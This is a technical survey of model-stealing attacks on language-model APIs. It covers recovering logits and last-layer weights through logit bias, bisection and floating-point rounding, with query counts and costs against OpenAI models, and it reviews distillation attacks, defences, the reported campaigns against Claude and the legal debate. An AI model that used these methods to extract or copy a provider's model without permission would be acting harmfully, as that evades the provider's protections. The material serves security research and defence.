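For example, suppose that a language model's only tokens are fox, dog and cat, with the same logits as before (3.2, 1.7 and −0.4), and that the API shows only the top two log-probabilities, which hides cat's. Adding a bias of 5 to cat raises its logit to 4.6, and the API then returns −0.264 for cat and −1.664 for fox. The difference between the original logits of fox and cat is therefore −1.664 + 0.264 + 5 = 3.6, which matches 3.2 − (−0.4).

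When the API shows five log-probabilities, R takes one place and the extractor can raise four other tokens into the remaining places with each query. That is 0.25 queries per logit, or 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This recovers every logit relative to R's, which is as much as the full log-probabilities would reveal.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get several lists from one request. They give one token, x, the largest bias, so that the model writes x repeatedly. They give four other tokens a smaller bias that brings them into the top five without displacing x. The API returns log-probabilities at every step, so a ten-token reply gives four logits for each of ten prompts: the original, the original followed by x, the original followed by two x's, and so on. For gpt-3.5-turbo, each request had about seven tokens of overhead. A request with a one-token prompt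 therefore used 2.25 tokens per logit for a one-token reply and 0.45 for a ten-token reply.

In theory, the extractor can recover five logits per query without the reference token, because the probabilities of all the tokens must sum to one, but this works badly in practice. If cat gets a bias of 30, its probability is so close to 1 that a 32-bit calculation rounds its log-probability to zero, which removes the tiny difference the formula depends on. The reference method still works with the same bias, because fox's log-probability is then −26.4, which is easy to measure. When Carlini and colleagues left out the reference token, they had to repeat queries with adjusted biases and used 0.64 queries per logit.

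### When the API shows only the top token's log-probability

An API could show only the top token's log-probability and restrict the bias to 0 or −1, so that users can't raise another token's logit to make its log-probability appear. Carlini and colleagues doubt that any real provider would impose such strict limits, but they found a method for this case too. Lowering token t's logit by 1 reduces its probability, and the softmax divides the difference among the other tokens. The top token's probability rises slightly, by an amount that depends on how likely t was.

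If t originally had probability p, the bias multiplies its share of the sum S by 1/e, so the new sum is

S′ = S·(1 − (1 − 1/e)·p)

The top token's logit hasn't changed. If its log-probability goes from y to y′, then y − y′ = ln(S′/S), which gives

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

In the example, a bias of −1 on cat raises fox's probability from 0.800 to 0.811, which implies that cat's probability is 0.022. The value of y from a single unbiased query can be reused for every token, so each further token takes one query.

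The method loses precision because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the top token's log-probability changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁷. For one with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the change is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near −0.22. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average probability is 10⁻⁵, and most tokens have probabilities far below that.

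If the API allows larger biases, the extractor can avoid this problem by choosing a bias that gives the hidden token a moderate probability, such as one half. To do this, the extractor must first roughly estimate the token's logit.

### Logit bias with no log-probabilities

An API that returns only a token can still reveal logits. Morris and Zhao set the temperature to zero, so that the API always returned the top token, and searched for the smallest bias that made the API return another token. In the example, the API still returns "fox" with a bias of 3 on "cat" but returns "cat" with a bias of 4, so the gap between their logits is between 3 and 4. Repeatedly halving this range brings the estimate as close to the actual gap of 3.6 as the extractor wants.

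This is the same bisection that finds a classifier's decision boundary from labels, except that the extractor varies the logit bias instead of the input. Unlike a language model's tokens, the bias can change in small steps, and it acts directly on the logits the extractor wants to measure.

Each search takes about log₂(B/ε) queries, where B is the largest allowed bias and ε is the tolerated error. Ten queries narrow a range of 100 to just under 0.1. A token whose logit is more than B below the highest can't become the top token through its own bias alone, but Carlini and colleagues found that for most models every token's logit was within 100 of the highest on the prompts they used.

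Biasing many tokens at once makes the search more efficient. If the API returns token k, then k's biased logit is at least as large as every other token's, so one answer gives hundreds of inequalities. The most useful biases give every token about the same chance of being returned, because the answer is then hardest to predict. With 300 biased tokens, an answer carries at most about 8.2 bits, so finding each logit to 18 bits after the binary point takes at least 3.0 queries per logit, assuming the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100. The best method used 3.7 queries per logit.

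The table shows all six methods. Precision is the average number of bits on which the recovered logits agree with the real ones.

| What the API shows | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 | 25,000 |
| Top five log-probabilities | No reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 | 64,000 |
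| Top log-probability | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
| Top token only | Search on one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Top token only | Search on many tokens | 5.4 | 15.7 | 540,000 |
| Top token only | Search on many tokens, with equal chances | 3.7 | 18.0 | 370,000 |

Hiding the log-probabilities therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 15 and reduces the precision by five bits. This protects the model much less than returning only labels protects a small ReLU network, because the extractor can apply the bias to each logit in turn instead of searching for rare inputs.

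### Answers that change between identical queries

These methods assume that the same query always gets the same answer, but the answers from OpenAI's API varied. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct 1,000 times for the log-probability of the same eight-token text after the same prompt, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.068. If the errors on the eight tokens were independent, the standard deviation per token was about 0.02, far too large for 23 bits of precision.

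Finlayson and colleagues noticed the same problem and guessed that the API was choosing at random between several slightly different versions of the output, perhaps from different hardware. To tell the versions apart, they left the top two tokens unbiased. The gap between those two log-probabilities doesn't depend on the biases given to other tokens, so it identifies which version produced an answer. The extractor groups the answers by this gap and continues until it has every logit for one version. This takes more queries because only three of the top five places are free for new tokens, and most answers come from other versions. With four versions, a list of 100,000 logits takes about 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

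### What the attack cost on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested the reference-token method on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI had given permission in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimensions they had recovered for all five models were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
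|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting ada's last layer took fewer than 20 million queries, and extracting babbage's took fewer than 40 million. The typical error in a weight was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage, after the best possible correction for the unknown matrix. The paper states at one point that the full extraction worked on all five models, but its results table marks the last three as not attempted, to keep the weights secure.

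Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimated the cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Collecting 4,096 complete lists of log-probabilities would take about 100 million queries and cost $512, or $2,724 if the API returned one of four versions of each answer. Both estimates are of the same order as the $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. All three are small compared with the cost of training such a model, but the last layer's weights alone aren't enough to run it.

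### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI had already removed an even cheaper source of logits around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues. Its API could previously return log-probabilities for the tokens in the prompt as well as the reply, so one long prompt gave a list for every position in it.

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and other providers about their attack before publishing it. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its API so that users could no longer use logit bias to change which tokens appear in the list of top log-probabilities. They could still see the list and bias the model's choice of token. Google also changed its API to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, though Carlini and colleagues don't describe the change.

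OpenAI's change stopped the methods that read the log-probabilities of biased tokens. Hayase and colleagues noted in May 2024 that the search using only the returned token was still possible, but at a much higher cost. Only the top token's log-probability remains useful, as Nazir and Finlayson explained in 2025, because it converts a gap between logits into a log-probability. In the example, fox has a log-probability of −0.224 and cat needs a bias of 3.6 to overtake it, so cat's log-probability is −0.224 − 3.6 = −3.824.

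How much protection the higher cost provides depends on the search method. Finlayson and colleagues put the price of 4,096 lists at $16,384 without log-probabilities, based on 800,000 queries per list. That query count fits a base-10 logarithm, but bisection needs base 2, which gives about 2.7 million queries per list and a price of about $54,000. The more efficient search over many tokens takes 370,000 queries per list, which would cost about $7,600 in total at the same price per query. Its total of 1.5 billion queries might be a bigger obstacle than the price, since a provider can limit how many requests a customer sends.

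An extractor also has to make the full number of queries only once, to find the subspace that contains the lists. After that, 4,096 logits determine the rest of any new list. Getting them takes about 1,000 queries with the reference-token method and about 15,000 with the token-only search. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could publish the subspace for everyone to use. It would remain valid until the provider changed the last layer.

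### Estimating probabilities from sampled text

If an API offers neither log-probabilities nor a logit bias, the extractor can send the same prompt many times and count the replies. For a token with probability p, the observed frequency after n samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating a token probability of 0.1 to a standard error of 0.01, a relative error of 10%, takes 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 samples. The number of samples needed for the same relative error is roughly inversely proportional to the probability, so a token with probability 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁸ samples.

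The same samples serve for every token, so each prompt needs only one set of 100 million. That is still 4,000 times the 25,000 queries that the reference-token method takes. A relative error of 10% also means an error of about 0.1 in the logit. Sampling for 4,096 prompts would take about 400 billion samples, or $2 million at the price that Finlayson and colleagues used.

Even that wouldn't produce complete lists, since many tokens have probabilities well below 10⁻⁶. If a token never appears in n samples, the extractor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. This gives an upper limit for the logit but not the exact value that the equations need. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full outputs from an API without a logit bias.

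Other settings can make sampling more informative. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an API might leak logits if users can choose any temperature, or any limit on how many top tokens the model samples from. Raising the temperature from 1 to T divides every gap between logits by T. At a temperature of 1, fox is about 37 times as likely as cat, but at a temperature of 2 it is only about 6 times as likely, so cat appears more often. The extractor multiplies the measured gap by 2 to recover the original, which also doubles the error. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this. In a large vocabulary, a higher temperature also spreads the probability over many more tokens.

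### The routes that remain

The search that uses only returned tokens should work on any API that accepts a fine-grained logit bias, always returns the top token and gives consistent answers. The newest evidence comes from *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, in which Chen and Gong (2026) used the search to extract the last layer of TinyStories-260K, an open model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. They ran the model on their own server, which returned no probabilities. The extraction took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, or 1.4 million for 96 prompts, and the recovered layer had a relative error of about four parts in a million, up to the usual unknown matrix. They recovered the whole layer from tokens alone, but it has only 32,768 weights.

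Chen and Gong also recovered the constant shift in the logits, which even a complete list of log-probabilities doesn't reveal. A logit bias wouldn't reveal it either if arithmetic were exact, but computers round larger numbers more coarsely. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart between 16 and 32, and twice as far apart between 32 and 64. Two sets of logits that differ only by a constant can therefore round differently after the same bias is added, and a carefully chosen bias gives them different top tokens.

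Under the paper's assumptions, at most 52 queries recover the exact logits of two tokens. One exact logit and the gaps between logits are enough to calculate all the other logits for that prompt. In the last layer of TinyStories-260K, exact logits make it possible to recover a vector of 64 numbers that every token's weights share and that can't be recovered from log-probabilities. Finding the exact logits took less than 2% of the token choices in that extraction, so almost all the effort still went into measuring the gaps.

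The 52-query limit applies if the extractor already knows roughly how large the logits are. Chen and Gong searched over two possible ranges and recovered the exact logits for all 128 test prompts on each of three widely used programs for running language models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). They used an open model with 0.6 billion parameters and needed about 118 queries per prompt on average.

The experiments didn't include any commercial API. The method needs logits that stay the same to the last digit, but they can change with the number of requests the server processes together. On two small models, the recovered values differed between batches of one and batches of four for 15 of 16 prompts. Logits from a busy commercial service may vary in the same way.

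A provider can hide the constant by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the user's bias. In tests by Chen and Gong, this removed every difference that the rounding had exposed. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, but it changed some when the bias made two tokens almost exactly tied. The subtraction preserves the gaps between the logits, so an extractor can still measure them with a logit bias.

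## Distilling a language model from text or from log-probabilities

An extracted last layer can't generate text by itself, so an extractor who wants a working language model usually distils one instead. The extractor sends prompts to the target model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller model, called the student, on the answers. Plain text is enough for this, so a provider that withholds log-probabilities limits how much the student can learn from each answer but doesn't prevent distillation.

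### Three training signals

The simplest signal is text that the teacher writes. If q is the probability that the student gives a token, the loss for a reply y to a prompt x is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The API has to return only the reply.

A second signal is the teacher's probability for every token at each position. The loss that *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) gives for this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the positions in the text:

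KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the teacher's probabilities, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the earlier example, the teacher gives fox, dog and cat probabilities of 0.800, 0.178 and 0.022, and the half-trained student gives 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Fox contributes 0, dog 0.226 and cat −0.042, for a total of 0.184. This calculation requires the API to return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or at least for the top k tokens.

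These two signals agree on average. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that, for a token y sampled from the teacher, ln p(y) − ln q(y) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. In the example, the estimate is 0 for fox, 1.27 for dog and −1.92 for cat. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, these average 0.184 again. The first term doesn't depend on the student, and dropping it leaves the text loss. Text adds sampling noise to the signal, which is also why labels are less efficient than probabilities for classifiers. The signals agree only if the API samples from the teacher's unmodified probabilities, and not if it always returns the top token.

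Training on the teacher's text also suffers from exposure bias. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) lists exposure bias alongside two other problems: the collected replies cover only some of what the teacher could write, and they may not suit the student's ability.

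On-policy distillation avoids exposure bias by having the student write the replies and the teacher score them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, give the usual loss, which needs only one number from the teacher for each token:

Aₜ = ln p(yₜ) − ln q(yₜ)

L = −Σₜ Aₜ ln q(yₜ)

Training treats Aₜ as a constant. If the student writes "cat", Aₜ is ln(0.022/0.15) = −1.92, so training makes "cat" less likely. If it writes "dog", Aₜ is 1.27, so training makes "dog" more likely. On average, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which is 0.224 in the example. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for assigning too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, such as "cat", whereas the forward KL of the second signal mainly penalises it for assigning too little to likely ones, such as "dog".

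| Training signal | What the API has to return | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | The generated text | None |
| Teacher's full probabilities | Log-probabilities of all tokens | One for each token in the vocabulary |
| Teacher's top-k probabilities | Log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens | k |
| Teacher's scores on student's text | The log-probability of each token in text that the user supplies | One |

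OpenAI's API stopped returning log-probabilities for supplied text in 2023. Without them, an extractor would have to send every prefix of the student's reply in a separate request and check whether the student's next token is in the top-k list. A 1,000-token reply would require 1,000 requests and about 500,000 input tokens. This method also works only if the API lets users supply the start of a reply.

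### Why top-k probabilities mislead the student

As with classifiers, training on full probabilities changes each logit in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ and stops when the student matches the teacher. A top-k list gives no value for the other tokens, and the simplest approach is to set them to zero. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, show what this does. If P is the total probability of the listed tokens, the changes become

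pᵢ − P·qᵢ for a listed token

−P·qᵢ for any other token

Training now stops when qᵢ = pᵢ/P for the listed tokens and qᵢ = 0 for the rest, even if the extractor doesn't rescale the list to sum to one. Suppose the top five tokens hold 60% of the probability, so P = 0.6. The student learns to give each of them 1.67 times its true probability and never to produce any other token.

Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect by training students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, with a teacher ten times as large. The loss in the table is the average of −ln q for the real next token, so lower is better:

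| What the student learns from at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| The real next token only | 2.81 |
| Teacher's top 5 | 2.96 |
| Teacher's top 5, with the remaining probability on the real next token | 2.78 |
| Teacher's top 50 | 2.80 |
| Teacher's top 300 | 2.76 |
| About 12 different tokens sampled from the teacher | 2.75 |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 |

A fall from 2.81 to 2.75 means that the student assigns the real next token about 6% more probability, as a geometric average. A student trained on only the top five probabilities did worse than one that had no teacher. Assigning the remaining probability to the real next token recovered 44% of the benefit of full distillation. Dividing it equally among the other tokens didn't help, and with the top 50 it raised the loss from 2.80 to 2.85, because real token probabilities are far from equal. Short lists did much less harm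 with image classifiers because their top few classes usually held nearly all the probability.

The extractor can remove this bias by sampling tokens from the teacher's distribution, with repeats, and using their frequencies as the target. Fifty draws might give fox 40 times, dog 9 times and cat once, for a target of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Any single target is inexact, but on average each token's frequency equals its true probability, even for rare tokens. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, the training update from about 12 sampled tokens differed in direction from the full-probability update by 4°, compared with 58° for the 12 most likely tokens and 30° for the 300 most likely.

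The results were similar for a student with 3 billion parameters, which learned from Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens. The loss was 2.37 without a teacher, 2.40 with the top 50 probabilities, 2.35 with sampled tokens and 2.34 with all probabilities. But the top-50 student scored 57.1 on a set of language tests, compared with 55.6 without a teacher, so training on even biased probabilities helped.

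Sampling also saves computation. Training on stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as full distillation and at most about 10% slower than training without a teacher. Storing Llama 3's full probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes.

Anshumann and colleagues ran the teacher themselves, but an extractor could collect the same samples through an API by repeating a request once per draw. An extractor who has both a top-k list and a sampled reply can also avoid the bias without extra requests. With the top two tokens listed, the loss uses 0.800 for fox and 0.178 for dog every time, and adds −ln q(cat) only when the teacher writes "cat". That happens 2.2% of the time, so the average contribution equals the missing term. The list removes most of the sampling noise without distorting the target, so a provider can't rely on the bias for protection.

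### When teacher and student use different tokenizers

A student can compare its probabilities directly with the teacher's only if both divide text into the same tokens. Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "foxglove" into "fox" and "glove", and the student's splits it into "foxg" and "love". The teacher gives probabilities for what follows "fox", but the student has no token boundary there, and its vocabulary may not contain "glove". *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping* (2025) therefore aligns both the token sequences and the vocabularies before calculating the KL divergence.

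Text avoids this problem because the extractor can split it with the student's tokenizer. Log-probabilities from a commercial API are most useful when the student shares the provider's tokenizer. Experiments usually avoid mismatched tokenizers by taking both models from the same family. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise uses a student and two teachers with the same vocabulary. The measured benefits of log-probabilities therefore come mostly from the easiest case, where the tokenizers already match.

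### Comparisons that change only the signal

Even in that case, the benefit can be small. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, trained students on the written answers in three test collections, with and without the teacher's logits for those answers. In 13 comparisons with the standard KL loss, adding the logits improved accuracy 11 times, and the changes ranged from −1.4 to +4.7 percentage points. Because the teacher didn't write the answers, these figures don't directly show the advantage of logits over teacher-written text.

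Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text and which KL divergence the student minimised. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion, using full probabilities. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, the best accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The loss mattered more, as forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Forward KL was also more reliable with sampled tokens in place of full probabilities.

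Student-written text did give 10% to 15% higher accuracy on a harder version of the arithmetic task. The teachers' answers in the main experiments averaged only about 100 tokens, so errors had little room to build up. In a test with answers of around 600 tokens, student-written text with reverse KL did best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

On-policy distillation normally requires the student to write new text, and the teacher to score it, throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* avoids this method partly because of the extra computation at every step. Zhao and colleagues instead had the student write all its replies before training and the teacher score them once. This beat the standard method for 14 of 17 pairs of models and was up to 11.4 times as fast.

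The result depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this as the share of the models' 64 most likely tokens that overlapped. A Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters had an overlap of 62.5% with its teacher. Its average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 18.3 to 44.9 with the standard method and to 57.4 with fixed replies, compared with the teacher's 62.1. In a Nemotron pair with an overlap of 89.3%, the student scored 74.1 with both methods, but fixed replies took less than a quarter of the training time. When the models are very different, the student's replies tend to grow longer and less like the teacher's during training, and the teacher's scores on them become less useful.

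If the student's replies were fixed, an extractor could do on-policy distillation with a single batch of scoring requests. However, in two of the pairs, replacing the student's replies with the teacher's, and changing nothing else, gave worse results. An API that scores supplied text may therefore help an extractor more than one that shows log-probabilities only for its own replies.

### Getting more from text alone

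Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a substitute for the teacher's scores that needs only text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. It gives each reply a score D and minimises

−ln σ(D(teacher's reply) − D(student's reply))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The student then learns by reinforcement learning to write replies with high scores. Both models keep training, because a fixed discriminator was easy to exploit. After about 300 steps, a student trained against one began to write replies of up to 1,300 tokens.

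Ye and colleagues collected 200,000 replies from GPT-5-Chat and trained students on them, both with GAD and with the ordinary text loss. GPT-4o graded the results. A Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary training and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. On a test set unlike the training prompts, ordinary training lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4.

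GAD needs no more queries than ordinary training, although the extractor also has to train the discriminator. Ye and colleagues call the best student comparable to its teacher, but the models' scores on this grading scale are all close together. Even a student with 3 billion parameters scored 45.8 before distillation. They also had no log-probabilities from GPT-5-Chat to compare with, so the experiment shows that better use of text helps, but not how much of the gap between text and log-probabilities it closes.

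### Removing information from the logits

A provider that returns logits could try to make them less useful for training. Fang and colleagues start from I(X; Z | Y), the conditional mutual information between the input X and the logits Z given the correct next token Y. Two prompts may both lead to "fox" but give different probabilities for "dog" and "cat", and a student model learns extra information from those differences. If the logits identified only the correct token, I(X; Z | Y) would be zero, and distillation would be the same as training on labels.

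The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix M = E + A·B, where E is the identity matrix and A·B is a correction of rank 32. The provider trains A and B to keep the correct token likely while turning the student's training update away from its original direction. The provider estimates that direction with a substitute student, much as some classifier defences do. In one run, the original and altered updates ended up about 102° apart.

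Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by a matrix can't increase I(X; Z | Y). But an invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either, and matrices of this form are usually invertible. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the experiments. The transformed logits still lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the hidden vector, so the defence doesn't stop an extractor from measuring the hidden dimension.

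The table gives the students' accuracy with the standard KL loss:

| Test and student | Written answers only | With teacher's logits | With defended logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen2.5 3B | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Qwen2.5 3B | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
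| Harder mathematics (MATH-500), Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |

In 11 of the 13 comparisons, a student trained with the defended logits did worse than one trained without logits. An extractor can discard the defended logits, just as it can discard distorted classifier scores, so at best the defence protects the model about as well as withholding the logits would. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.8% to 50.4%.

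### Changing the text

If the API returns only text, the provider has to change the text itself. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of doing this. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. The last column gives the accuracy that ordinary users would get from the protected teacher, calculated from the percentage losses in the paper:

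| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, mathematics (MATH-500) | Student, code (HumanEval+) | Student, conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 78.4% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
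| 15% deliberately wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Most of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions. With 500 questions, a score near 68% has a standard error of about two points, and a rise from 91.5% to 93.9% on the code test means four more problems solved. Wrong answers steadily lowered the conversation score, but they harmed users' mathematics results far more than the student's. Jiang concludes that an answer useful to customers is also useful for distillation.

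The experiment is weaker evidence for that than it appears. The results table doesn't include the student's scores before distillation, and Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable. If the student had little to learn from these answers, it would score about the same whether a defence worked or not. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, from the same family, with an extractor who didn't try to filter out bad answers. The tests left out defences that change how the teacher chooses its tokens, such as antidistillation sampling. Fang and colleagues describe that method as shifting the token probabilities so that training on the resulting text raises a student's loss.

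Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can withhold those steps and return only the answer. In Jiang's test, removing the steps was the only change that greatly reduced the student's mathematics score, and it didn't reduce the code score at all. But the size of the effect is doubtful. Jiang's teacher solved each problem before the defence removed the steps, so its final answers should have stayed the same, yet its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The filter may have removed or damaged many answers too, in which case the student also learned from faulty data. The teacher's separate thinking mode was also switched off, so the test removed the explanations that users can normally see in answers, not the hidden reasoning that commercial providers withhold.

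### The campaigns against Claude

The largest reported distillation campaigns appear to have used text alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, all Chinese AI companies. It bases these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

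Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so, according to its report, the companies used services that resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The companies mainly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

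Anthropic's report doesn't mention token probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text, states that people who distil Claude or GPT-5 can get only generated text. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, found no evidence that the distillers had obtained token-level probabilities. Both sources suggest that the distillers worked from text alone, though neither is a technical description from Anthropic.

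If they are right, withholding log-probabilities didn't prevent distillation on this scale. It may still have made distillation harder or less effective, but nobody has reported how many exchanges the companies would have needed with log-probabilities, or how much their models gained. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that gain. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 200,000 replies that Ye and colleagues collected for an academic experiment.

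The campaigns also show that text can carry a form of the on-policy signal. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as a reward for reinforcement learning. A grade is much less detailed than a log-probability for every token, but any API that returns text can provide one.

### Whether distillation is theft

Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way to train models, but objects to competitors using it without permission. It argues that they acquire capabilities far more quickly and cheaply than they could by developing them independently. It also warns that the copies probably lack the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that distillation campaigns undermine American export controls on chips. The US government has taken a similar position. In April 2026, the White House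 warned in a memorandum of industrial-scale campaigns by Chinese organisations, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objects to the term "distillation attack" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He notes that companies and universities routinely train models on the outputs of other developers' models, and that Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" done so with OpenAI's. Lambert would call the Chinese companies' conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because he thinks the problem is how they got access. He fears that laws against distillation itself would mostly harm academics and small companies.

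Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft under current US law. It doesn't copy the model's code, and AI-generated text generally has no human author who could hold copyright. Distillation also doesn't by itself use a patented method. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see ordinary outputs.

Sokhansanj thinks the best argument on the other side is that thousands of coordinated accounts can reveal more about a model than an ordinary customer could learn. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could request online. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj thinks false identities and attempts to evade account bans are a stronger basis for legal action, under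 computer fraud law.

Both sides agree that the fraudulent accounts were wrong, but they disagree about how much the campaigns contributed to Chinese models. Anthropic claims that those models' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American ones, but its report doesn't measure this. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek has one of China's most powerful models despite having by far the fewest exchanges.

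Sokhansanj adds that the trade-secret argument would be different if distillers had obtained token-level probabilities or full hidden reasoning. Withholding these outputs may therefore give a provider some legal protection, though it doesn't stop anyone from training on the text.

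## What users and researchers do with log-probabilities

A provider that withholds log-probabilities to protect its model also withholds them from customers and researchers who aren't trying to copy it. Most APIs already return none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models from many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each position. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and all of xAI's models.

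### Scoring answers and given texts

To grade a language model on multiple-choice questions, a researcher can label the options A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. This requires one probability per option at a single position. A list of the 20 most probable tokens usually includes all four letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, found that GPT-4o's list consistently included the answer letters.

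Another method scores the text of each option. If option y has ℓ tokens and follows question x, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, calculates

score(y) = (1/ℓ) · Σⱼ ln p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Dividing an option's total log-probability by its number of tokens keeps long options from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Suppose one option has two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.9 and −0.7, and another has four at −0.5 each. Their totals are −1.6 and −2.0, but their averages are −0.8 and −0.5, so the longer option scores higher after the division.

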